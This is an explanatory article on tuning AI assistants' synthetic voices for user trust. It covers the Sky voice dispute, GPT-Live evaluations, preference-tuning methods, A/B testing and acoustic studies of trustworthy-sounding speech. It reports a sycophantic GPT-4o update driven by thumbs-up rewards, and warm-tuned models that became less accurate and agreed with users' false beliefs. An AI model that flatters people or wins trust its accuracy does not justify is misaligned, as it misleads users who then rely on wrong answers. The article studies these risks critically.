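# Should AI assistants be allowed to optimize their voices for user trust?

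## Voice assistants and what it means to tune a voice for trust

A voice assistant is a computer program that people talk to and that answers aloud. Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa made such programs familiar in the 2010s, mostly for short commands like setting a timer. Newer assistants run on large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and can converse on almost any subject. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, counting both dictation and conversation. The voice that answers them is synthetic, meaning that a computer generates it.

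A company has to decide how its assistant's voice sounds, and it can make the voice lower, slower or warmer for all users or for individual ones. Trust-optimized tuning means choosing or training a voice because it scores higher on users' trust, acceptance or continued use. The scores may come from questionnaires, records of how long people keep talking, or side-by-side comparisons like those OpenAI ran on the pleasantness of GPT-Live, the voice system it released in July 2026. People have disagreed for several years about whether companies should be free to do this, and the answer depends partly on what they can change.

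### How an assistant produces speech

ChatGPT's first voice mode, which OpenAI launched in September 2023, was a cascade of three models. A speech-to-text model transcribed the user's words, a language model wrote a reply, and a text-to-speech model read it aloud. The average wait was 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024). The language model received only a transcript, without the user's tone, and it couldn't laugh or express emotion in its answer. Engineers still like cascades because they can replace one part without changing the others. Most practical systems still had this design in early 2026, according to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026).

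In May 2024 OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a single neural network that both takes in and produces audio. It answered in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person. The conversation still went in turns, which Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, attribute to the turn detector, a tiny separate model that predicted when the user had finished. If the prediction came too early, the assistant cut the user off, and if it came too late, the reply felt sluggish. Because the detector relied on silence, the assistant could interrupt a user who had paused to think.

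GPT-Live is a full-duplex model, which *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) defines as a model that can hear and speak at the same time. It has no turn detector in the audio path. Many times a second, the model selects whether to speak, wait or interrupt, and it passes harder questions to a larger language model while the conversation continues. Full-duplex models can also produce backchannels, the short "mhmm" or "yeah" that shows a listener is paying attention while someone else talks. Early full-duplex models came with one role and one voice. *PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) introduced a model that lets developers set the role in writing and the voice with a sample of recorded speech.

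### What a developer can adjust

Text-to-speech services show the options most clearly because developers enter the words and the delivery separately. Google's developer guide, *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, describes a model that reads a transcript verbatim. The developer picks a voice and can write a direction such as "warm and enthusiastic" in a separate field. The same sentence can therefore sound cheerful or flat, hurried or slow.

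Google offers 30 ready-made voices, each with a one-word label, such as "Firm" for Kore, "Warm" for Sulafat and "Knowledgeable" for Sadaltager. Developers can search a library of hundreds more by accent, pitch, perceived gender and persona (the character an assistant presents through its voice, manner and wording). They can also describe a voice in ordinary language and have the system generate it, or copy the voice of a speaker who has recorded their consent. OpenAI's *Text to speech* lists similar controls, including accent, intonation, speed, emotional range and whispering.

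| Feature | What the listener notices | Effect on the words |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | How high the voice is, and how it rises and falls | None |
| Pace and pauses | How fast the speech goes and where it stops | None |
| Timbre | The quality that separates two voices of equal pitch and loudness, such as breathiness | None |
| Accent | Where the speaker seems to come from | None |
| Apparent age and gender | Who seems to be speaking | None |
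| Emotional tone | Cheerfulness, calm, urgency, boredom | None if the transcript stays the same |
| Sighs, laughs, breaths | Signs of a body and a mood | Adds sounds, no words |
| Acknowledgements | "Mhmm" or "got it" during the user's own speech | Adds words |
| Persona | A consistent character | Usually changes them |

Prosody is the part of spoken delivery that a transcript leaves out, made up of pitch movement, pace, loudness and pauses. In the interview *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (2025), Anuschka Schmitt, an information systems researcher at the London School of Economics, observes that a voice usually sounds human because of a combination of features rather than any single one.

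Acknowledgements, or backchannels, are new, and developers can now control how often they occur. In *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models*, Züfle, Polák and colleagues (2026) attached a small network to PersonaPlex. At each moment, the network estimates the probability *p* that a human listener would begin a backchannel. The model must produce one whenever *p* reaches a threshold *τ*, so a lower *τ* gives more of them. On a standard benchmark, the setting that produced the most backchannels raised their frequency from 0.046 to 0.259. But it also made the model take over during a speaker's pause in 77% of synthetic test cases, up from 48%.

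Twelve annotators then rated how appropriate the backchannels sounded, on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the model 4.37, real human listeners 4.34, and backchannels at random points 3.77, with no significant difference between the first two. The network learned when people in recorded conversations tend to say "uh-huh", and its training did not test whether it had understood the speaker. But a person who hears a well-timed "mhmm" will probably take it as a sign of understanding, and OpenAI describes the feature as a way for users to know that ChatGPT is following along.

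Words and delivery are harder to separate in a model that composes and speaks its reply in one step. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) encourages developers to set tone, pace and conversational style through the system prompt, the standing written instructions a model receives before a conversation. An instruction to be warmer may well change what the assistant says as well as how it sounds. Measuring how the voice alone affects a listener requires keeping the words constant, which is easy with text-to-speech but much harder in live conversation.

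### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust here means a user's willingness to rely on the assistant. Researchers measure it by asking people for ratings or by watching what they do. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the assistant deserves that reliance because it is accurate and serves the user's interests. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with trustworthiness.

Suppose an assistant is nearly always right about cooking times but often wrong about bus times. A user with calibrated trust relies on it to time a boiled egg but checks the timetable before leaving for the bus. The company then gives the assistant a warmer, steadier voice without making its bus times more accurate. If the user stops checking the timetable, their trust has increased even though the assistant is no more trustworthy, and they will miss some buses.

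Schmitt has this kind of worry. Her team reviewed earlier research and real cases and concluded that the more lifelike a voice is, the more people overestimate what the system can do. She attributes this to stimulus generalization, the tendency to apply past experience to similar new things. People respond to a human-sounding voice as they have learned to respond to humans, even when they know they are talking to a machine. She argues that in surgery or financial advice, a very human-sounding voice could lead people to trust the system too much.

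Users can also trust an assistant too little. Some ignore good advice because it comes in a flat or irritating voice, and a more trusted voice would bring their trust closer to what the assistant's accuracy justifies. A rise in trust ratings can therefore be good or bad, and a company that tunes on the ratings alone can't tell which, because it hasn't compared them with the assistant's accuracy.

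### Customization and personalization

Customization means the user chooses the voice, while personalization means the system adapts the voice using data about the user. The distinction is old in software. Dempsey (2004), in *Personalization*, drew attention to it in a report on online services, which contrasted systems that users configure themselves with systems that adapt to users automatically.

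Product writing tends to blur customization and personalization. Android Authority's *Gemini Live's native audio model helps it speak more like a human* (2025) uses "personalize" for the speed, tone and accent settings in Google's spoken assistant, but users change those settings themselves, so this is customization. The "affective dialog" option in Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* looks more like personalization in the strict sense, because the model adapts its delivery to the user's tone.

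A user who picks a slower voice knows what has changed and can change it back, but may never notice the changes an adaptive voice makes. Affective dialog responds to how a user sounds at the moment. A company with a longer record of the same person could also learn, for instance, that this customer accepts more recommendations from a gentle voice in the evening. Usually, the company chooses a few voices for everybody, an approach that falls between user choice and individual adaptation. The best-known dispute over an assistant's voice began with such a choice.

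### The Sky dispute

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o with a voice called Sky. Many listeners thought it sounded like Scarlett Johansson. In the 2013 film *Her*, Johansson voices an operating system that a lonely man falls in love with. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted the single word "her" on the day of the demonstration. OpenAI paused Sky on 19 May, and Johansson released a statement, which Quartz printed in full.

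She wrote that Altman had asked her the previous September to be the voice of ChatGPT. He had told her she could put consumers at ease about the upheaval AI was bringing and that people would find her voice "comforting". She declined. Two days before the demonstration, by her account, Altman contacted her agent and asked her to reconsider, but the system was public before they could talk. She then hired lawyers, who asked OpenAI how it had made the voice.

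OpenAI replied in *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) that Sky was the natural voice of another professional actress, whom it would not name for privacy reasons. Altman stated that the voice was "never intended to resemble" Johansson's. The company's timeline puts the casting call in May 2023, the recordings in June and July, and Altman's first conversation with Johansson, about a possible sixth voice, on 11 September. It dates his second approach to 10 May 2024, three days before the demonstration, though Johansson remembered it as two days before. Documents that OpenAI shared with The Washington Post, summarized in TechRadar's *The ChatGPT ‘Sky’ assistant wasn't a deliberate copy of Scarlett Johansson’s voice*, also suggest that the company hired the actress months before Altman called Johansson.

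According to Michigan Public's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024), a speech laboratory at Arizona State University compared ChatGPT's Sky voice with the voices of about 600 professional actresses at NPR's request. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others, but the laboratory's models often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's voices as closer still. Sky's voice was slightly higher in pitch than Johansson's, more expressive and a little less breathy.

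OpenAI's casting criteria matter more to the question of trust than whom Sky resembled. The published criteria include "An approachable voice that inspires trust" and a "warm, engaging, confidence-inspiring, charismatic voice with rich tone". More than 400 actors applied, casting directors cut the list to 14, and an internal team helped choose the final five. In *Do Not Mess With Scarlett Johansson* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that 400 auditions for five places are enough to get very close to a target voice without digital alteration. He was writing about imitation, but the same reasoning applies to trust, so a company can tune a voice for trust through casting alone.

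Mowshowitz still favoured letting users have the voice they want, including a real person's if that person consents and gets paid. Soon afterwards, a user of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, disagreed and asked what norms AI voices should follow. The user reasoned that, if Johansson's account was right, OpenAI had wanted to use her voice to make people trust its model more, and people who trust a model more are easier for it to persuade. The user also foresaw that a company could do this more systematically by playing slightly different voices to different groups of users, keeping whichever version held their attention longest, and repeating the process. Voices would then probably become more persuasive over time, even if nobody at the company intended it.

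One reply held that machines should sound robotic. Six years earlier, Willison (2018) had posted a remark by the writer Stewart Brand that synthetic voices should sound synthetic. Most policy proposals since then do not go that far. Disclosure rules would require an assistant to say aloud that its voice is artificial, much as OpenAI already requires developers who use its text-to-speech service to tell their users. A fixed-persona policy would confine an assistant to a small set of published voices that do not adapt to the user. Limits on optimization would let companies design any voice they like but forbid them to select or train one for certain effects, such as more trust than the assistant's accuracy justifies.

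## What developers tune voices for now

When OpenAI cast the first ChatGPT voices in 2023, it asked for one that "inspires trust". Three years later, it published scores for how pleasant GPT-Live's conversations were and how well they flowed, but none for trust. At least one other developer names trust as a goal. The usual ways of tuning a voice would work as well on trust ratings as on pleasantness ratings.

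### How OpenAI tested GPT-Live

Evaluators compared GPT-Live with Advanced Voice Mode, the turn-based system it replaced, in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. They judged turn-taking, interruptions, conversational flow, how natural the interaction felt, and which system they preferred overall. OpenAI charted the results and wrote that evaluators "strongly preferred" the new models. *ChatGPT's voice feature gets another upgrade!* (Rocky, 2026) and *GPT-Live review* (Indriawan, 2026) give the same numbers.

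| System | Preferred over Advanced Voice Mode | Flow (mean, out of 7) | Pleasantness (mean, out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1 | 75.7% | 4.96 | 5.19 |
| GPT-Live-1 mini | 69.2% | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Advanced Voice Mode | (50% would be a tie) | 3.80 | 3.82 |

The larger model gained 1.37 points on pleasantness and 1.16 on flow, which is a lot on a seven-point scale. OpenAI didn't state in its launch post how many evaluators it used or how it recruited them. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also points out that OpenAI compared GPT-Live only with its own older system.

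The preference figure doesn't measure the voice alone, because evaluators who chose GPT-Live may have liked its timing, its sound or its answers. OpenAI had remastered all nine voices. GPT-Live-1 at its highest reasoning setting, with GPT-5.5 handling the harder questions, scored 84.2% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while Advanced Voice Mode scored 45.3%.

Indriawan liked the new system but warned that a more natural voice makes a wrong answer sound more convincing. She based the warning on her own experience of a customer support queue, and her employer sells a competing kind of support software. Still, none of the published measures would detect this problem, because they don't record whether evaluators believed the assistant when it was wrong.

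The safety tests have the same gap. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) has scores for eight kinds of content, including self-harm, personal data and emotional reliance, but none for persuasion or misplaced trust. Red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave before its release, did cover "scams and manipulation", but OpenAI gave no separate results for that category. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025.

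Businesses that build on GPT-Live have their own measures. When OpenAI opened the model to developers in September 2026, the language-teaching company Speak reported almost 80% fewer interruptions of its learners than with earlier turn-based systems. Yelp, which uses the model to answer restaurants' phones, reported better "call handling rates" and callers who spoke in fuller sentences. Fewer interruptions clearly help learners who need time to recall a word. A call handling rate is harder to interpret because it could rise when callers get what they want or when they accept what the voice offers.

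OpenAI brought GPT-Live-1.1 to ChatGPT on 15 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the model has more natural accents across languages and more varied short phrases for telling users that it is searching. It also came with new voices for French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mexican Spanish, and an English voice called Bubbie. Developers got access in November. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model also recognizes letters and numbers more reliably and follows instructions better.

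OpenAI presents all of these changes as making the assistant more natural or useful, but the search phrases could also affect trust. "Let me look that up" is true and helpful when the assistant is searching, and it fills a silence while the larger model works. It may also make the assistant sound diligent, so that a user checks the result less carefully.

### Sesame, Hume and Amazon

Sesame, a voice startup, is more direct about trust. In *Crossing the uncanny valley of conversational voice* (2025), Brendan Iribe, Ankit Kumar and the Sesame team say they want to create conversational partners that build confidence and trust over time. They aim for "voice presence", the quality that makes a spoken interaction feel real, understood and valued, and plan to achieve it through emotional intelligence, conversational timing, awareness of context and a consistent personality.

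Sesame has named trust as an aim, but its published listening test measured naturalness. Listeners compared the company's generated speech with recordings of people. They had no clear preference when they heard the clips alone, but favoured the human recordings when they also heard the preceding conversation. Sesame has not published a measurement of users' trust or a comparison of that trust with the assistant's accuracy.

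Hume, another startup, sells what it calls an Empathic Voice Interface, which estimates a user's feelings from their voice and adjusts its delivery. According to its documentation, Hume trains the interface on human reactions to optimize for positive expressions such as happiness and satisfaction. This is close to optimizing for trust, since satisfied users tend to come back, and people can be satisfied with a wrong answer. When Hume compared the interface's third version with GPT-4o in 2025, it asked people to rate qualities such as empathy, expressiveness, naturalness and response speed.

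Amazon's speech model Nova Sonic, also from 2025, adapts its delivery to the user's tone and pace, much as Google's affective dialog does. Amazon says this makes conversation more natural. Companies across the industry mostly talk about naturalness and emotional fit, and occasionally mention trust as a goal. None of these documents describes a voice trained directly on trust ratings.

### How preference tuning works

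Training voices on trust ratings would take little new technology. Developers can already tune speech using listeners' preferences, and the procedure is the same whatever quality the listeners are judging.

It begins with pairs of clips. A speech model reads the same sentence twice, perhaps with different pacing or emphasis, and a listener picks the better version. After many such choices, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes in a clip and gives it a number, *r*. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two of these numbers into the probability that a listener prefers clip A to clip B:

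P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If both clips have the same reward, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is 1 higher, it is about 73%. A gap of about 1.14 gives 75.7%, the rate at which evaluators preferred GPT-Live-1 to its predecessor. Training adjusts the rewards until the formula fits the listeners' choices as closely as possible.

The developer then goes back to the speech model. It generates new clips, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of delivery that scored well more likely. Left alone, this can go wrong, because the speech model may drift towards odd sounds that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

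average reward − β × distance from the original model

The larger β is, the closer the voice stays to where it started. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the speech model directly on the pairs, but the listeners' choices still determine which way the voice changes.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues built a large version of this system in *SpeechJudge* (2025). They collected human judgments on 99,000 pairs of clips from a range of text-to-speech models, asking which clip sounded more natural and whether the words were intelligible. Their reward model, which reasons in writing before it judges, agreed with listeners on 77.2% of test pairs, compared with 72.7% for a classic Bradley–Terry reward model and less than 70% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also showed that their model can serve as the reward when training a speech generator.

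The reward model agrees with people on only 77.2% of pairs, but that is enough to push a voice in a consistent direction over many rounds of training. The direction depends on the question people are asked. If a developer replaced "Which clip sounds more natural?" with "Which speaker would you trust more?", the rest of the procedure could stay the same. Nobody would need to know which pitch or pace makes people trusting, because the reward model would learn the pattern from their answers.

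If Schmitt is right that people overestimate lifelike systems, even a company that trains its voices only for naturalness will raise trust as a side effect.

### How an A/B test could favour persuasive voices

Laboratory studies collect listeners' opinions, but a company with millions of users can also observe how people behave. The repeated trials that the LessWrong user predicted would be A/B tests, in which users are randomly assigned different versions.

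Suppose a shopping assistant recommends a delivery subscription. The company tests two voices on 100,000 customers each, and 10.0% accept the offer from the first voice and 10.4% from the second. With groups this large, the difference is unlikely to be chance, so the company keeps the second voice and tests it against a new variant. This process selects for acceptance, even if everyone involved thinks they are looking for a better voice. If ten tests in a row each produced the same 4% relative improvement, acceptance would climb from 10% to almost 15%, though real gains would probably shrink as the easy improvements ran out.

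The test can't show why the second voice won. It may have been clearer, so more customers understood a worthwhile offer, or it may have sounded so confident that fewer customers compared prices. To find out which, developers would need to test the voices on bad recommendations as well as good ones.

Session length has a similar problem. People may talk longer to a voice because it is helping them, because they enjoy it, or because it makes ending the conversation feel rude. A slower voice also lengthens sessions simply because the same words take longer to say. On the blog Chatbots Behaving Badly, Markus Brinsa (2026) gives the example of a support bot that soothes an upset customer for twenty minutes. The session may appear as a success on the company's dashboard, although the customer spent that time waiting for help.

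These arguments are about what could happen. Cases from text models are the best evidence that ordinary approval scores can change a model's behavior in ways its developer didn't intend.

### Two precedents from text models

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

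OpenAI explained the causes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this signal weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In A/B tests before the full release, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the numbers looked good.

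A voice that sounds impressed by users' ideas could get through the same process. If users give it more thumbs-up ratings, it will also do better in the A/B test. Experts may hear that something is wrong, but developers may overrule them because the results are positive.

The second precedent concerns warmth, one of the most common labels for a pleasant voice. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models on replies they had rewritten in a warmer style. They then asked the original and warm versions questions with checkable answers, on subjects such as medicine, trivia and conspiracy theories. The original versions had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the model and task, and the warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average.

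The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. Warm models were also more likely to agree with false beliefs the user stated. Other copies that the researchers trained on colder replies did about as well as the originals or better, so the damage probably came from the warmth itself rather than from retraining in general.

The study used text, and its warm models produced different wording. A text-to-speech system that reads a fixed transcript in a gentler tone can't make the transcript less accurate. But words and delivery are harder to separate in GPT-Live, so a company that tunes such a model to sound warmer would need to recheck the model's answers. If warmth did lower the model's accuracy while raising users' trust, both changes would make that trust less well calibrated.

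### What companies keep to themselves

OpenAI has described one large test of GPT-Live on real conversations. Before the launch, the company sent a growing share of live voice sessions to both GPT-Live and the old system, according to Uberti and Malkani. Users heard only the old system, while engineers measured delays, server capacity and failures in GPT-Live. Because users never heard GPT-Live, the test could not have measured its effect on trust or session length.

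According to OpenAI's release notes, the voices a person sees "may vary by region and account", so the company can give different voices to different people. A gradual rollout would explain the variation, so it isn't evidence of an experiment on persuasion. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it doesn't judge success by time spent or clicks and cares more about whether people have done what they came to do, but that it also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. A voice that people find trustworthy or hard to give up could increase those return visits.

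Public documents don't show whether any company has selected a voice by measuring user trust. They leave out the rejected voices, the questions put to listeners in unpublished tests, and the weight given to each answer in training. Outsiders can measure the effects of a released voice, but a company could have arrived at the same voice by optimizing for clarity or for trust. Users noticed the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update within days, but they learned about the thumbs-up signal only when OpenAI chose to explain it, a week after the release.

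## Listening tests of which voices sound trustworthy

A company that trained a voice by asking listeners "Which speaker would you trust more?" would need them to roughly agree on what trustworthy speech sounds like. Psychologists have tested for such agreement by playing people short clips, often a greeting or one sentence, and asking them to rate how trustworthy each speaker sounds. The psychologists also measure the recordings to learn which sound properties go with high ratings.

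### An Essex test of human and synthetic voices

In *Evaluating trustworthiness across ethnically diverse human and commercial synthesised voices* (2025), Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann of the University of Essex played 12 voices to 180 adults in the UK (60 White, 60 Black and 60 South Asian). Six voices were human, a man and a woman from each of the same three groups. The other six were commercial text-to-speech voices with British, Nigerian and Indian accents.

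Every speaker said three bland sentences of seven syllables, such as "Hi, the shops are still open." The human speakers recorded each sentence twice, first in their natural tone and then while trying to sound trustworthy. After each clip, listeners rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the speaker sounded trustworthy.

The researchers then estimated how the rating changed with each acoustic measure when the other measures stayed the same.

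| Measure | What it describes | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pitch | How high the voice is on average, in vibrations of the vocal folds per second (Hz) | About +0.4 for 20 Hz more |
| Speech rate | How fast the person talks, measured here by how long a sentence lasts | −0.59 for each extra second |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio (HNR) | How much of the sound is clear tone and how much is noise, such as breath or hiss | −0.15 for each extra decibel |
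| Jitter | Tiny irregularities in the timing of the vocal folds' vibrations | −0.17 for each percentage point |
| Shimmer | Tiny irregularities in loudness from one vibration to the next | −0.08 for each percentage point |
| Cepstral peak prominence | How far the voice's regular tone stands out from the noise; breathy voices score low | −0.06 for each extra decibel |
| Long-term average spectrum | The average energy of the sound across low and high frequencies | +0.01 for each extra decibel |

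Listeners therefore preferred faster, higher voices with little jitter or shimmer. How much the pitch varied within a sentence made no detectable difference.

Listeners marked down voices with a high HNR, which is odd because a high HNR means a clear voice, and they also marked down the jitter and shimmer that make a voice rough. The small number of speakers may explain this. In every ethnic group, the woman had both a higher pitch and a higher HNR than the man, so the statistical model could easily have overestimated both the benefit of a high pitch and the harm of a high HNR. The table is therefore not a reliable guide for developers designing a voice.

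When the six human speakers tried to sound trustworthy, their ratings rose by 0.97 points, even though they said the same words and had no examples to copy. They were also no more honest in the second recording than in the first. If ordinary people can gain that much by trying, a company that can generate and test thousands of versions of a sentence could probably gain at least as much.

The synthetic voices scored about 0.9 points higher than human voices speaking in their natural tone. Some of that gap may come from sound quality, because the human speakers recorded themselves at home on their own microphones. The synthetic voices scored about the same overall as human speakers who were trying to sound trustworthy (p = 0.35), although the paper's abstract reports that the human voices scored higher. Only the White human speakers scored higher than the synthetic voices.

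### Speaker and listener ethnicity

In the natural human recordings, listeners rated White speakers 0.77 points higher for trustworthiness than Black speakers and 0.53 points higher than South Asian speakers. When the speakers tried to sound trustworthy, the gaps were 0.50 and 0.62 points, respectively. Ratings of the synthetic voices did not differ significantly between British, Nigerian and Indian accents.

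Listeners did not favour their own group. Black, White and South Asian listeners all rated White human speakers highest. Black listeners gave higher ratings in general. In the test with natural recordings, their ratings were 0.46 points higher than those of White listeners and 0.39 points higher than those of South Asian listeners.

Each group was represented by only one man and one woman, so ethnicity is hard to separate from personal habits of speech. In his natural tone, the Black man took an average of 2.68 seconds to say sentences that the White man said in 1.47. Listeners who prefer fast speech would have rated him lower for his pace alone. But Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues warn against explaining the gap entirely by acoustics. Listeners in Britain may have learned to associate the majority's way of speaking with competence, in which case preferring a certain pace or pitch is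 partly a social bias.

A reward model trained on ratings like these for preference tuning would also learn the bias, even without data on the speakers' ethnicity. The lack of a gap among the synthetic voices is mildly reassuring, but a voice cloned from a real person would keep much of that person's way of speaking.

### Why studies of pitch disagree

A developer would also want to know whether the Essex results hold for other voices and listeners. *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?* (Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann, also 2025) reviews 24 studies from 2012 to 2024. Twenty-one dealt with pitch. Two of those measured the pitch of the listener's own replies to a machine. The results of the other 19 follow.

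| Voices | Higher pitch sounded more trustworthy | Lower pitch sounded more trustworthy | No significant effect | It depended on the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (11 studies) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Machine (8 studies) | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The results for machine voices look more consistent, but in some of those experiments researchers changed more than pitch. For example, an "urgent" voice built for a simulated fire emergency was higher, faster and more varied than a calm voice. Listeners trusted the urgent voice more, but it is unclear which of these changes raised their trust.

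Some of the conflicts come from how researchers ask the question. In 2014 McAleer, Todorov and Belin had 320 people rate 64 Scottish voices saying "hello", and men with higher voices were rated more trustworthy. Two years later, Tsantani and colleagues made higher and lower versions of 33 of those voices and asked people to choose between them, and people tended to choose the lower ones.

Listeners' backgrounds matter too. Listeners in the 2014 test tended to trust voices with a lower harmonics-to-noise ratio (HNR), but when Baus and colleagues played the same recordings to people in Spain, they tended to trust voices with a higher HNR. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues suggest that people may value clarity more when listening to a foreign language.

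The situation can also reverse which voice listeners prefer. In a test of male voices, listeners trusted a low voice more when the words were friendly and a high voice more when the words were hostile, perhaps because a higher pitch makes a hostile man sound less threatening. For advice about mental wellness, people leaned towards a lower, slower and softer voice, although the difference was not significant.

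*What makes a conversational agent sound trustworthy?* (Yu and Levitan, 2024) tested 900 clips from Amazon's text-to-speech system on 210 Americans. The clips were emotionally supportive questions, such as "How is your life at the moment?", in a male or female voice with one of 45 combinations of pitch, loudness and speed. The highest-rated combination, a male voice at medium pitch and speed, averaged 4.13 out of 5 for trustworthiness. The five lowest-rated combinations were all fast and averaged between 2.90 and 3.14.

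This seems to contradict the Essex result that faster speech sounds more trustworthy, but the two studies tested different speeds. The Essex speakers' averages work out at roughly 140 to 280 words a minute, while Yu and Levitan's fast clips averaged about 290 for the female voice and 320 for the male. People may like brisk speech until it sounds rushed, and they may also dislike feeling hurried when someone asks how they are.

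### Listeners disagree with each other

Even within one study, where everyone hears the same clips and answers the same question, people give very different ratings. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Yu and Levitan got an alpha of 0.21 for trustworthiness.

Low agreement could mean that people answer carelessly. Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri tested this in *Attractive synthetic voices* (2025) by playing some clips twice. At the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, they had 75 Americans listen to four actors and four synthetic voices, each saying "Kids are talking by the door" in neutral, happy, sad and angry styles. Listeners rated how attractive each voice was and how much they would like to interact with the speaker.

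| Rating | Agreement with one's own earlier rating (alpha) | Agreement with other listeners (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Willingness to interact | 0.77 | 0.21 |

Each person's ratings were fairly consistent, so most of the disagreement between people was real. About a third of the variation not explained by the type of voice and its emotion came from some people giving higher ratings in general than others. Differences in taste could account for much of the rest.

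The human voices averaged 4.28 out of 7 for attractiveness and 4.10 for willingness to interact, compared with 3.45 and 3.49 for the synthetic voices. Listeners rated both kinds of voice higher when they heard them as happy and lower when they heard them as sad or angry.

The Essex listeners preferred synthetic voices to people's natural tone, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Bruder and colleagues used professional actors and asked about attractiveness, which tends to go with trustworthiness but isn't the same thing. They also made their synthetic clips in December 2022, before OpenAI launched its first voice mode.

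Even those older voices were hard to recognize as synthetic, and today's would probably fool more people. When Bruder and colleagues asked which clips came from a computer, listeners identified 86% of the human clips correctly but only 55% of the synthetic ones, and they had the most trouble with synthetic voices that sounded angry. Listeners who had suspected during the first part that some voices were artificial did no better than the others.

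### Matching a voice to the listener's personality

If people differ in the voices they like, a developer would want to predict each person's taste. An old idea is that people like those who resemble them. Nass and Lee found in 2001 that people preferred computer voices with a personality like their own. In 2007, Dahlbäck and colleagues found that people preferred a voice assistant with their own accent, regardless of its expertise in the subject. If trust works the same way, a matching accent could make people trust an assistant with little expertise.

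Newer evidence is less encouraging for this idea. Nass and Lee's voices had artificial settings for pitch and speed, so Hackney, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions*, used clones of real people's voices. They picked the most and least extraverted man and woman from an earlier group of volunteers and cloned the four voices with ElevenLabs software. 146 students at the Georgia Institute of Technology took a short personality test and heard either the two male or the two female voices, each reading a five-minute text about job burnout. The students rated each voice on a standard questionnaire about robots, which covers likeability and perceived intelligence but not trust.

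If people like similar voices, extraverted students should have liked the extraverted voices more and the introverted voices less. The researchers tested this by correlating students' extraversion with their ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. The correlation was −0.02 for the extraverted voices. It was 0.28 for the introverted voices, so more extraverted students tended to rate those voices higher than less extraverted students did, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Across all the voices, extraverted students did not give significantly higher ratings (0.12, p = 0.149).

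The voice mattered more, at least for the female speakers. Students gave the extraverted woman 3.35 out of 5 for likeability and the introverted woman 2.79, while the two men scored about the same as each other. But each type had only one speaker, so the students may have liked that woman's voice for some other reason. Agreeable students gave higher ratings for likeability and intelligence, whichever voice they heard.

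Hackney and colleagues didn't specify their analysis of the introverted voices in advance, so the 0.28 may not replicate. They also point out that a monologue gives listeners little chance to build rapport. Still, a short personality questionnaire looks like a poor way to choose a voice for someone.

### Why this makes personalization attractive

Listening tests have not found one voice that everyone trusts. Which voice sounds trustworthy depends on the listener, the words, the situation and how the researcher asks the question. This variation gives a company with many users a reason to tune voices for trust by assigning different voices to different people.

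Suppose half of an assistant's users rate voice A at 6 for trustworthiness and voice B at 2, and the other half do the reverse. A company that uses one voice for everyone gets an average rating of 4 whichever it picks, but a company that gives each user the voice they rated higher gets 6. If all users rated the voices the same way, personalization would not raise the average.

The company could find each person's favourite voice by trying a few on them and keeping the one that gets the best response. Alternatively, it could train a model on millions of such trials to predict which voices suit which kinds of user.

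Some researchers already recommend adjusting voices in response to signs of user trust. In their review, Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues advise developers of customer service voices to track satisfaction and conversation length, and suggest adapting pitch and speed to a user's mood and personality. For automated financial advisers, they recommend monitoring how many people abandon the conversation. If trust declines, they suggest adjusting the pitch or speed a little and running another A/B test.

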